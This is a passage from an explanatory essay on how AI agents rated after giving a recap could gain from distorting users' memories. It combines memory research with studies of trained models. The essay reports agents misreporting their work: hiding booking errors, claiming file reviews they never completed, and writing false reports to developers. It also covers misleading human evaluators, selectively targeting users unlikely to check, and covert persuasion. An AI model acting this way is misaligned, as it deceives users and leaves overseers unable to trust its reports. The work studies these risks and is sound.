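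That second viewing also inflates the measured harm, as the accurate summary did in the road sign experiment. A group that saw only the first set would have avoided this problem. Asking participants whether each detail had appeared in the first set, the second or both would have shown how many had confused the two sets.

The experiment shows that people who have just seen an edited picture often describe the original wrongly, even when they know about the editing. It doesn't show how many of them had a false memory, or whether the errors would last until the next day. It also doesn't show whether the label helped, because no group saw the pictures without one. The participants were remembering photographs of strangers and public figures, whereas people who edit their own holiday pictures choose the edits and can compare the results with their memory of the day.

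### Deepfakes compared with plain text

Several experiments tested how manipulated videos affect false memories before Pataranutaporn and colleagues did, although they believed their study was the first. Some used deepfakes, videos in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. These experiments also compared the videos with written versions of the same claims, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment with four sets of pictures did not do.

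In the *Face/Off* experiment, 436 people read descriptions of six film remakes, two of them made up. Half of the descriptions came with a short clip. For the made-up remakes, the clip was a deepfake that film fans had posted online, such as one with Will Smith in *The Matrix*. Participants then said whether they had seen each remake, seen clips of it or heard of it, and the researchers counted any of these answers as a memory.

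| Invented remake | "Remembered" after text and a deepfake clip | "Remembered" after text alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |

The clips made no reliable difference for any of the films. The average rate of 49% is harder to interpret, because claiming to have heard of a film is a weak kind of memory. The study also had no baseline for how many people would claim to know an invented remake that nobody had described to them. A real *Captain Marvel* film had come out in 2019, a year before the supposed remake, and some people may have been thinking of that. Still, 41% of those who claimed to know the invented *Captain Marvel* remake said it was better than the original.

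The clips helped people recognize the real remakes. Murphy and colleagues told participants that some of the remakes might be inventions and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each was to be real. Real remakes scored 71 with a clip and 62 without one, while invented remakes scored about 30 with or without a clip.

In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn (2022) showed 682 people fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake. Some people reported remembering the fake events, but the deepfakes did not consistently raise the rate of false memories.

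Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, tested deepfakes of the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald in invented scandals on 443 people. An undergraduate with no special training made the deepfakes for the study using online tools. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of people falsely remembered the event after reading text, 14% after a deepfake video or audio recording, and 25% after a better video from a paid service. The researchers found no consistent advantage for video over text, although these rates seem to favour video. The paid service's video made people less willing to vote for Harris, but the audio alone had a larger effect. Neither changed whether people said they would vote for McDonald.

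In a larger study by the same university, with more than 2,000 people, video and text produced false memories at almost the same rate. According to The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* (2024), 23% of people claimed to remember an invented interview after watching a deepfake, compared with 22% after reading about it. The text also reduced people's willingness to vote for the politician by 13%, compared with 4% for the video.

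Text alone produced a rate of 6% in one of these studies and 22% in the other. For the invented remakes, the rate ranged from about 40% to 73% depending on the film. The subject of the false claim and the way researchers ask about it seem to matter more than whether a video accompanies it.

The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes experiments by Hwang and others and by Lee and Shin in which people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfake videos than as text alone or text with a photograph. But Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that deepfake videos of politicians were about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio.

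In the Lisbon example, the agent could support its claim about the morning flights with a generated image of a search page showing every flight as full. The evidence from films and politicians suggests this might be little more persuasive than a plausible sentence alone. The image could matter more if the user doubted the claim and asked for proof.

### Fake videos of people's own experiences

*Face/Off*, by Murphy and colleagues, describes two older experiments in which fake video had a strong effect. Both used events the viewer had taken part in, unlike film remakes and political interviews, which people mostly hear about. In one, a 2010 experiment by Wade and others, participants did a gambling task alongside another person, and some later saw a fake video of that person cheating. Those who saw it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as those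 who only heard that such a video existed. In the other experiment, people who saw a fake video of themselves cheating were more likely to come to believe they had done it.

These results may differ from those on deepfakes because people are more likely to want proof of an accusation of cheating than of a film remake. The comparison groups also differed, since being told that a video exists gives people less detail than reading a full account of what it shows. People may also sign a statement because they trust the video, even if they don't remember any cheating.

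Users of Sora, an OpenAI app that the company closed after six months, recorded their faces and then generated videos of themselves in any scene they described. Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist and journalist, interviewed some of them for Longreads. Andrew Deutsch had made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly seemed to remember the climb. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said. Another user, Elena Piech, was most unsettled by videos in which the app's invented living room roughly resembled hers.

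Both knew that the events had not happened, so these are not false memories in the usual sense. Two people's impressions also don't show how common such feelings are. Loftus told Requarth that people would easily reject a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison if they had never been to one. Piech's living room was a more plausible setting. The anecdotes suggest that researchers should test realistic videos of the viewer, with repeated viewing and a delay of several weeks, none of which the CHI experiment included.

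A deepfake video can influence what people think of the person in it even when they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or to immoral behaviour, some after reading a warning that it was a deepfake. The video still had some influence even on those who said they believed the warning, although the way the researchers framed the task could explain part of this. If the same is true of ratings, a false picture of a past interaction could change the score a user gives even if the user knows it is false.

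## Why an agent that is rated later could gain from changing what users remember

If a false sentence or picture can raise one user's rating of an agent, training on many users' ratings could teach the agent to produce such falsehoods regularly. None of the experiments described so far measured how users rated an agent after it gave them a false recap, so this is an inference from their results and the way training works.

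### The event, the recap, the memory and the score

Let *e* stand for the event (the booking session), *a* for the account of it in the agent's recap, *m* for what the user remembers when asked for a rating, and *s* for the score. The memory depends on both the event and the recap, and the score depends on the memory:

(*e*, *a*) → *m* → *s*

By the time of the recap, the event is over and only the recap can still vary. Across many users with the same booking, the mean score is

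sum over all *m* of *P*(*m* | *e*, *a*) × *s*(*m*)

The mean score weights the score that goes with each possible memory by the probability that a user has that memory after this event and this recap. Training raises this mean by making some recaps more probable than others.

The formula doesn't compare the recap with the event, so training would reinforce any recap that raises the score, whether or not it is accurate. If a user wrongly remembers that the hotel went over budget, an accurate recap would correct the mistake and raise the score. If the user correctly remembers an error by the agent, a false recap could raise the score.

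The agent does not need to intend any of this. Language models make mistakes when they summarise, and some of those mistakes make the agent's work look better. If summaries with such mistakes get higher scores, training makes similar summaries more likely, whether the first ones were errors or lies. A reward model doesn't solve the problem, because if it predicts users' scores accurately, it also predicts the higher scores they give when a falsehood has misled them into thinking the work was better.

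### The Lisbon booking in numbers

Suppose users who recall the agent's error, the late flight they had not asked for, give two stars and all others give four. If *p* is the share who recall it, the mean score is 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*. The highest and lowest values of *p* in the table come from the road sign experiment with AI-written summaries, rounded to whole percentages.

| What the recap says | Users who recall the error | Mean score |
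|---|---|---|
| The user wanted to land before noon | 84% | 2.32 |
| Nothing about the arrival time | about 74% | about 2.52 |
| The user asked only to arrive on Saturday | 45% | 3.10 |

These numbers are only an illustration, because the percentages come from a test about a road sign in an animated accident and the star values are hypothetical. The middle row is even less certain because it relies on the earlier estimate that harm from the false summary made up about three-quarters of the gap.

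The false recap scores 0.78 stars higher than the accurate one, which is the gap between the two scores (2 stars) multiplied by the drop in the share of users who recall the error (0.39). A much weaker falsehood that misled only five more users in every hundred would still add 0.10 stars, and about 3,000 ratings, split evenly between the two recaps, would usually be enough to detect that difference. The accurate recap also scores about 0.20 stars lower than saying nothing about the flight.

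False recaps would weaken the agent's training to book the right flight. Under the same assumptions, an agent that booked the right flight would earn four stars. Booking the late flight would lower its rating by 1.68 stars with accurate recaps but by only 0.90 with false ones, so the incentive to book the right flight would be little more than half as strong.

A recap can also change users' ratings without changing what they remember, and this could favour honesty. If an accurate recap included an apology, and this led users who recalled the error to give three stars instead of two, the mean would be 3.16, slightly above the 3.10 for the false recap. A recap that denies the error could hardly apologise for it. Which recap earns the higher rating therefore depends partly on how users respond to an admission, which the memory experiments did not measure.

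### What has to be true for the argument to work

The agent can gain only if the user gives the rating after the recap. The recap can't change a score the user has already given, although it could still affect a later rating of the agent as a whole.

The gain also depends on users not checking the original conversation. Suppose a share *k* of users check it whatever the recap says, and so recall the error. If these users give two stars whether the recap is false or accurate, the gain from the false recap shrinks to 0.78 × (1 − *k*), which stays above zero until everyone checks. If they take off another star for the false recap, the gain is 0.78 − 1.78*k*, which disappears once about 44% of users check. Training would then favour falsehoods that users can't easily check. For example, the original conversation shows what time the user asked for, but it may not show whether the agent ever searched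 for morning flights.

For high scores to make false recaps more common, training also has to credit the recap for the score. A developer could prevent this by applying the score only to the agent's messages during the booking, or by having a separate program fill in a fixed template for the recap. But a recap that was false by accident would still distort the score for the booking.

Finally, the model has to produce false recaps often enough for training to compare them with accurate ones. The penalty *β* · *d* discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, so the final rate of false recaps depends on the starting rate. With the usual measure of *d* and a simple choice between the two recaps, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of the false recap by exp(0.78/*β*). If the model starts with a false recap in one case out of 100, it ends at about 5% when *β* is 0.5 and about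 96% when *β* is 0.1. If it starts at one in a million, 10,000 training conversations have only about a 1% chance of containing a false recap, so training would probably have nothing to reinforce. Ordinary mistakes in summaries are far more common than one in a million.

The percentages in the example also depend on users not fully discounting what the agent tells them. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models people who do correct for such influence. A persuader makes a person more likely to recall evidence for one side and less likely to recall evidence for the other. The person is perfectly rational and knows about the persuader's influence. If no favourable evidence comes to mind even with the persuader's help, the person concludes that there was probably little of it, and the attempt backfires. Averaged over all cases, the persuader does not change the person's belief.

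Manipulation can still benefit the manipulator in Leung's model because it makes very favourable beliefs more common. This helps a seller with a high price, since only buyers who are nearly sure of the product will pay it. Similarly, manipulation could produce more top ratings if users gave them only when they were nearly sure that an agent had done well. Leung's model covers only which true evidence people recall, not false memories, but a rational user could correct for false recaps too. For example, a user who knew that the agent always said "you only asked for Saturday" would learn nothing from hearing it.

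Real users probably correct much less than this. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who could use both AI summaries and user reviews to make a decision. Most said they were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. But the summaries influenced the decision more than the reviews did about twice as often as people ranked them first, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

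### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a closely related problem in the theory of training from human feedback, where the evaluator can't see everything a system did. The evaluator infers what probably happened from what they can see, and prefers whichever outcome seems better on that basis. If the developer trains on these preferences as though the evaluator had seen everything, the system does best by making its work look as good as possible.

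In one example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log shows no message about a package, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns during training to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a worse way of behaving over the best one because it looks better to the evaluator, the selected behaviour must have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by more than they would have overestimated the best behaviour, which makes the agent look better. In "overjustification", the agent reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it, but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to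 a doctoral student spending a whole hour with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

A false recap that makes the user remember the booking as better than it was resembles deceptive inflation, but Lang and colleagues' proof does not cover it. They assume that what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent does. They mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely tells its client that their value is rising, but they exclude such cases from the analysis. They also assume that the evaluator is "stateless", meaning that nothing in the evaluator's mind changes over time.

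The proof does not extend to the user's memory, even if we count the recap as part of the world and the memory as the observation. The theorem holds only if the same events always produce the same observation, but after the same false summary, some people chose the right road sign and others did not.

Two of their other results do apply to memory. If the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, looking good and being good become the same thing, which agrees with Leung's finding that manipulation cannot change a rational person's average belief. Even a developer who knows exactly how evaluators form their beliefs may be unable to work out what the evaluators want, because different events can leave them with the same belief. For example, a user who really asked for any Saturday flight and one who only remembers doing so might give identical ratings for different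 reasons.

### Systems that change the people who reward them

A model with a "stateless" evaluator can't represent someone whose mind changes between the event and the rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that can. In it, a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they evaluate each action, and the AI's actions can change that state. The developer therefore has to choose which version of the person's evaluation counts.

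In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob would at first score this action at −100, but once he believes in the conspiracies he scores it at +100. If each action gets the score Bob would give at that moment, the system loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it gains overall only from the third step. If Bob's final state of mind determines every score, the system gains after a single step, because his original score of −100 is never counted.

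Carroll and colleagues call this second objective, "final reward", a "carte blanche for influence incentives" and argue that the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles it. A delayed rating resembles it even more closely, because the user gives no score when the flight confirmation annoys them and rates the whole booking only after reading the recap.

They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that the system may do best by doing nothing. Their examples show that these failures are possible, but they include no measurements of people, so they can't show how easily an agent could change anyone's memory or how long the change would last.

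The framework also treats a change of belief like a change of preference, although Carroll and colleagues say separating the two would often be better. The distinction matters for a false recap. People might reasonably disagree about whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count, but a misled traveller still prefers to land before noon and is wrong about whether they asked for it. An obvious standard for this case is the score the user would give with an accurate account of the booking. Carroll and colleagues mention evaluation under correct beliefs as a possible objective, but a developer would have to find out what that score would be.

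### Ratings that users give in hindsight

Delayed ratings do have an advantage over immediate ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a user who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the AI can influence that prediction. They trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. The assistant knew the features of three products and the customer did not. After training on immediate ratings, one assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required.

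Liang and colleagues scored each purchase on how well it served the simulated customer. A product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. In one set of runs, training on immediate ratings produced an average customer rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average purchase score of −0.71. When customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating it, the average rating fell to 0.41 and the average purchase score rose to 0.18.

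They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
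| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned the outcome. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward harmful advice and that information about outcomes can help.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings an evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who could see the entire future. The possible error in comparing two outcomes is at most

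*γ*^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − *γ*)

Here *N* is the number of later steps the evaluator sees, *γ* (below 1) is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at any step. If *γ* is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit falls from about 3.1 when *N* is 10 to about 0.05 when *N* is 50.

The proof assumes that the evaluator sees those steps correctly. The formula does not include forgetting, so in it waiting longer always helps. In the human study, people read the outcome on a screen in the same session and did not have to recall anything from a week earlier. Liang and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that judgements about outcomes people have experienced are much less uncertain than predictions, and "thus less influenceable".

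That is probably right for an outcome that lasts. The owner of a television can look up its resolution, and a traveller who landed at four in the afternoon is unlikely to remember landing at eleven. It is less convincing when applied to what the user asked for or what the agent said it had checked.

The method also depends on keeping the outcome information separate from what the trained assistant tells the user. Liang and colleagues explain that the assistant can't exploit errors in their simulated outcomes, because its answers don't affect them. If an agent writes its own recap just before the user rates it, the outcome information is no longer separate from what the agent says.

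### From the laboratory to a real user

The 0.78-star gain depends on the assumption that users respond to a recap of their own booking as strangers responded to a summary of an animated accident. The effect may be smaller for users, because the people whom Chan and colleagues questioned about a robbery lost nothing if they misremembered the knife, whereas the traveller had a stake in the booking, having made plans for Saturday. A personal stake should make people pay more attention to a detail and be more likely to notice an error in a recap. But people have accepted altered scores for their own psychological symptoms and then changed how they rated those symptoms, so a personal stake does not fully protect them.

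The requested arrival time is also more central to the booking than the sign was to the accident. Many viewers in 1978 had hardly noticed the sign, but the traveller set the deadline, saw the agent miss it and was annoyed. A drop from 84% to 45% in the share who remember the deadline would therefore be surprising. A falsehood about a minor detail should be easier to plant, but it would usually change the score less. For example, misleading 40 more users in 100 about something worth 0.2 stars would raise the average score by 0.08 stars, the same as misleading four more in 100 about something worth two stars.

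The invented claim that the morning flights were full may avoid this trade-off, because a user can remember the deadline and the late flight perfectly and still believe the claim.

A false account can change a judgement as well as a memory, as the AI-generated police report did in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. But their participants judged other people's conduct, not the system that wrote the report.

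A saved transcript protects users only if they open it, and a deceptive AI assistant misled people about videos they could have checked themselves. Users who don't open the transcript must rely on memory, and *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people who had worked with AI were worse at recalling which contributions were their own. They made the most mistakes when they had done some steps themselves and left others to the AI, and they were overconfident in their answers. A user might therefore have trouble rejecting a false recap such as "You suggested the afternoon flight."

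Users have more trouble telling similar sessions apart when they have worked with one agent for a long time. After 30 bookings, a user may remember what usually happens better than what happened in March. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes an experiment in which participants imagined being a secret agent on a series of missions and later answered questions about the first one. Participants who were warned that reports can contain mistakes were less likely to accept false details on a recognition test. A user who has read many accurate recaps may instead come to trust them, and so be more likely to accept a false detail in a later one.

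On the other hand, a long relationship gives the user more chances to catch a falsehood, and the loss of trust could outweigh the gain. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait, which raises engagement today and lowers it later. Suppose a user who discovers one false recap gives one star less in each of the next 20 ratings. If training counts all of those ratings, a false recap that gains 0.78 stars lowers the expected total once the chance of discovery exceeds about 4%. If training counts only the rating that follows the recap, the later loss has no effect. The loss could also be missing from the data because a user who stops using the agent gives no more ratings.

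## What trained models have been found to do

A brief search in December 2026 found no experiment in which researchers trained a model on delayed ratings and checked whether it learned to misstate past interactions. The full sequence, in which a false recap changes a memory, raises a score and so shapes the next version of the agent, is therefore still a prediction, though researchers have tested several parts of it.

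In a shopping study by Liang and colleagues, simulated customers rated an assistant after learning how their purchase turned out. The assistant said nothing between the outcome and the rating, so it could not give a recap. Training on these ratings made the model more truthful, even on tests unrelated to shopping. Its average score on one set of truthfulness tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

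In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), an agent writes notes after each session with a simulated user, and training rewards notes that capture the preferences the user expressed. The reward compares the notes with what the user said and doesn't use a rating from memory. Such a reward should penalize a note that the Lisbon traveller had asked only to arrive on Saturday, whereas a user rating the note from memory might reward it.

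### Models trained to win approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to a false recap that training has produced. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asks the agent to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to react badly when the agent mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training the agent learned not to mention it. Instead, it said that the booking had succeeded, discouraged the user from making the trip, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

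Training on approval had therefore taught the agent to misstate what it had just done. But the user had never seen the error, so the agent could deceive them without changing a memory. The lie is more like the invented claim that the morning flights were full than a false claim about what the user had asked for. The ratings also came immediately, before the user could discover that there was no ticket.

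Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this behaviour by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the agent instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data did little in simulated therapy, the setting where they tested it most closely, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

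The therapy setting also showed that an agent can mislead selectively. The researchers made 2% of the simulated users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The agent learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An agent could perhaps learn in the same way to give false recaps only to users who seem unlikely to check. A developer looking at average behaviour would probably miss such targeting, since standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change in the therapy agent.

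Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to justify their harmful replies, and the models consistently presented them as harmless. The paper gives examples but does not report how often this happened. Training agents to seek approval over as many as ten steps of conversation was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour that is rewarded only a week later. The researchers also wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment shows how ratings that reward deception affect a model, but not how often real users give such ratings.

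Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program. The table compares the models before and after training on human approval or a stand-in for it.

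| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more correct after training, but people approved of it more often. In the experiment in the first row, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of the answers before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than guessing at random, even though they earned more for correct judgements. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that people ran.

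The models also misled evaluators who had not supplied the ratings used in training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The evaluators could also look at the passage while they judged an answer, so access to a record may not protect a user who has only a few minutes to check it. But unlike the Lisbon traveller, the evaluators had no experience of their own to compare with the model's claims.

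### Ratings and stored memory in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept the flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not measure the effect of the ratings alone.

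OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive response from users and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode supports only part of the argument, because it involved flattery rather than false accounts of the past. It shows that a company has trained a model on users' ratings, and that users can approve of behaviour the company considers harmful. An overly agreeable model could distort memory by confirming what a user wrongly remembers, as human interviewers did when they confirmed people's invented answers.

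OpenAI also intended the update to make better use of ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user for later conversations. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did. Williams and colleagues had warned that memory features might let a user's ratings train harmful behaviour that appears only with that user.

In 2025, ChatGPT stored information about past conversations, and user ratings influenced its training. OpenAI's account does not mention ratings that users gave after hearing a description of an earlier conversation. It also covers only one update, so it can't show how OpenAI or other companies use ratings now.

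An agent can give a false recap even if it was never rewarded for one, because it may save a mistake to memory and repeat it later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested what happens after an agent goes along with a user's claim. On one set of tasks, the agents' later work failed 43.4% of the time if they had saved the claim to memory, compared with 17.8% if it stayed in the first conversation. If the Lisbon traveller wrongly said that the hotel was over budget, the agent might save the complaint and later present it as a fact about the booking.

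### How agents describe their own work

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have done things it had not done, then defended the claims when challenged. The group used people and AI agents to generate more than 1,000 conversations. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it could run code on its own laptop. The group was probing for surprising behaviour, so this count does not measure how often o3 makes such claims in ordinary use.

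User approval may have little to do with o3's claim that its answer came from a laptop, because users have no obvious reason to prefer such an answer. Models learn from text written by people, who own laptops, so o3 may have filled a gap with what a person would plausibly say. An agent could falsely claim to have searched for morning flights in the same way.

Newer tests do provide rates. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. The instructions put no pressure on the models to lie, and each model could process all the files at once. The researchers checked the models' claims against a log of what each agent had opened, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. The table gives the results for five of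 the models and for all 12 combined.

| Model | Reviews with a file unread | Of these: admitted the gap | Of these: left it out | Of these: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
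| All 12 models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and false claims as misleading, and by that definition 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. False claims matter more for memory, because an omission doesn't give the user a wrong detail to remember. Grok-4.6 did best of the five models on false claims, though it rarely told users what it had skipped. The false claims also hid worse work, since agents that made them missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

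False reports are also common in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had given to software developers in real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). In one session, an agent told a user that it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent found the fault only after the user restarted the server and saw the same errors.

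Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn, and found that 69.3% overstated the agent's success. Users may be less likely to complain when an agent understates its success, so overstatements could make up a smaller share of all errors.

Users seem to dislike these errors once they discover them. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in the disputed cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the failed work, which an honest report would also have revealed.

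These rates don't show that training on approval caused the false claims. But Yang and colleagues describe two training projects in which models learned to praise work that an automated system was scoring. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what software tools will return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores rose without any gain in accuracy. An assistant in the SALMON project began to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect. A person might see through such praise more easily than an automated judge, or might not notice it.

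Some reports also shift towards what should have happened, much as Bartlett's readers changed the folk tale. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final reports. The reports mentioned only about one action in 11. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report drifted back towards the plan, even though a user would most want to know about the departures. For example, an agent that planned to search for morning flights but skipped the search might report that it had searched.

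Asking an agent whether it admits mistakes is unlikely to reveal whether it does. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their habits, and in 96.4% of answers they said that they openly admit mistakes when correcting themselves. In actual tasks they did so 22.9% of the time. Open admission was the most common behaviour for only one of the 14 models, so the gap can't be explained just by models reasonably choosing their most common behaviour in every answer.

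A model's honesty can also depend on what it expects to earn a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of training, before OpenAI had given the model any safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described graders who rewarded finishing a task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

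The choice of documents had little effect on the honesty of the version from early in training but a large effect on that of the late version, and a second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, gave the same result. A model like this might give accurate recaps if it expected someone to check them, and false ones if it expected only a user's score to count. But the experiment used implanted beliefs, and safety training may weaken the tendency in the models companies release.

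Most of these measurements come from coding and file review, where agents do much of the work out of the user's sight. They also concern work the agent has just finished. None gives a rate for recaps of a conversation from the previous week. Those recaps could be more accurate if the agent looks up the transcript and less accurate if it relies on its own notes.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

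Even an agent that tries to influence people may have little success in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it, because commercial chatbots often draw on earlier conversations, which could make people trust them more. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary version for the eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

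The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to a change of about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about 21 points.

One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the covert group never saw the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who received the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

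This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's opinions without their noticing, but memories differ from opinions. People base their view of basic income on their values and on what they have heard from many sources, and they can remember an argument against that view perfectly and still keep it. A memory of a booking concerns a single event and can be right or wrong. The agent may be the only other source of information about that event, and the user may accept its version without feeling that anyone is trying to persuade them. An agent giving a recap also doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the booking, because the conversation is already about it.

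The result is more relevant to the rating, which is itself an opinion. A user might accept a false detail without changing their view of the agent, just as most of these participants kept their view of basic income. Timing could also matter. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. This difference is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random. However, a recap would usually come even closer to the rating than these openings came to the survey.

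People in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the control group to consider the chatbot biased, although they trusted it about as much and used it about as often. On five-point scales, they were 0.13 points less willing to recommend it and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. If a false recap lowered ratings by a similar amount, the loss would exceed the 0.08 stars gained in the earlier example from a falsehood about a minor detail, but not the 0.78 stars gained from one about the missed deadline.

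## What reduces the effect, and what that suggests for the design of agents

Agents sometimes give false accounts of their own work, so their users need some protection. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested several ways to protect witnesses: warning them about false accounts, teaching them how memory goes wrong, and changing how interviewers ask questions. Developers could adapt most of these methods, though one can make an agent's false recap more harmful.

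### Warnings before and after a false account

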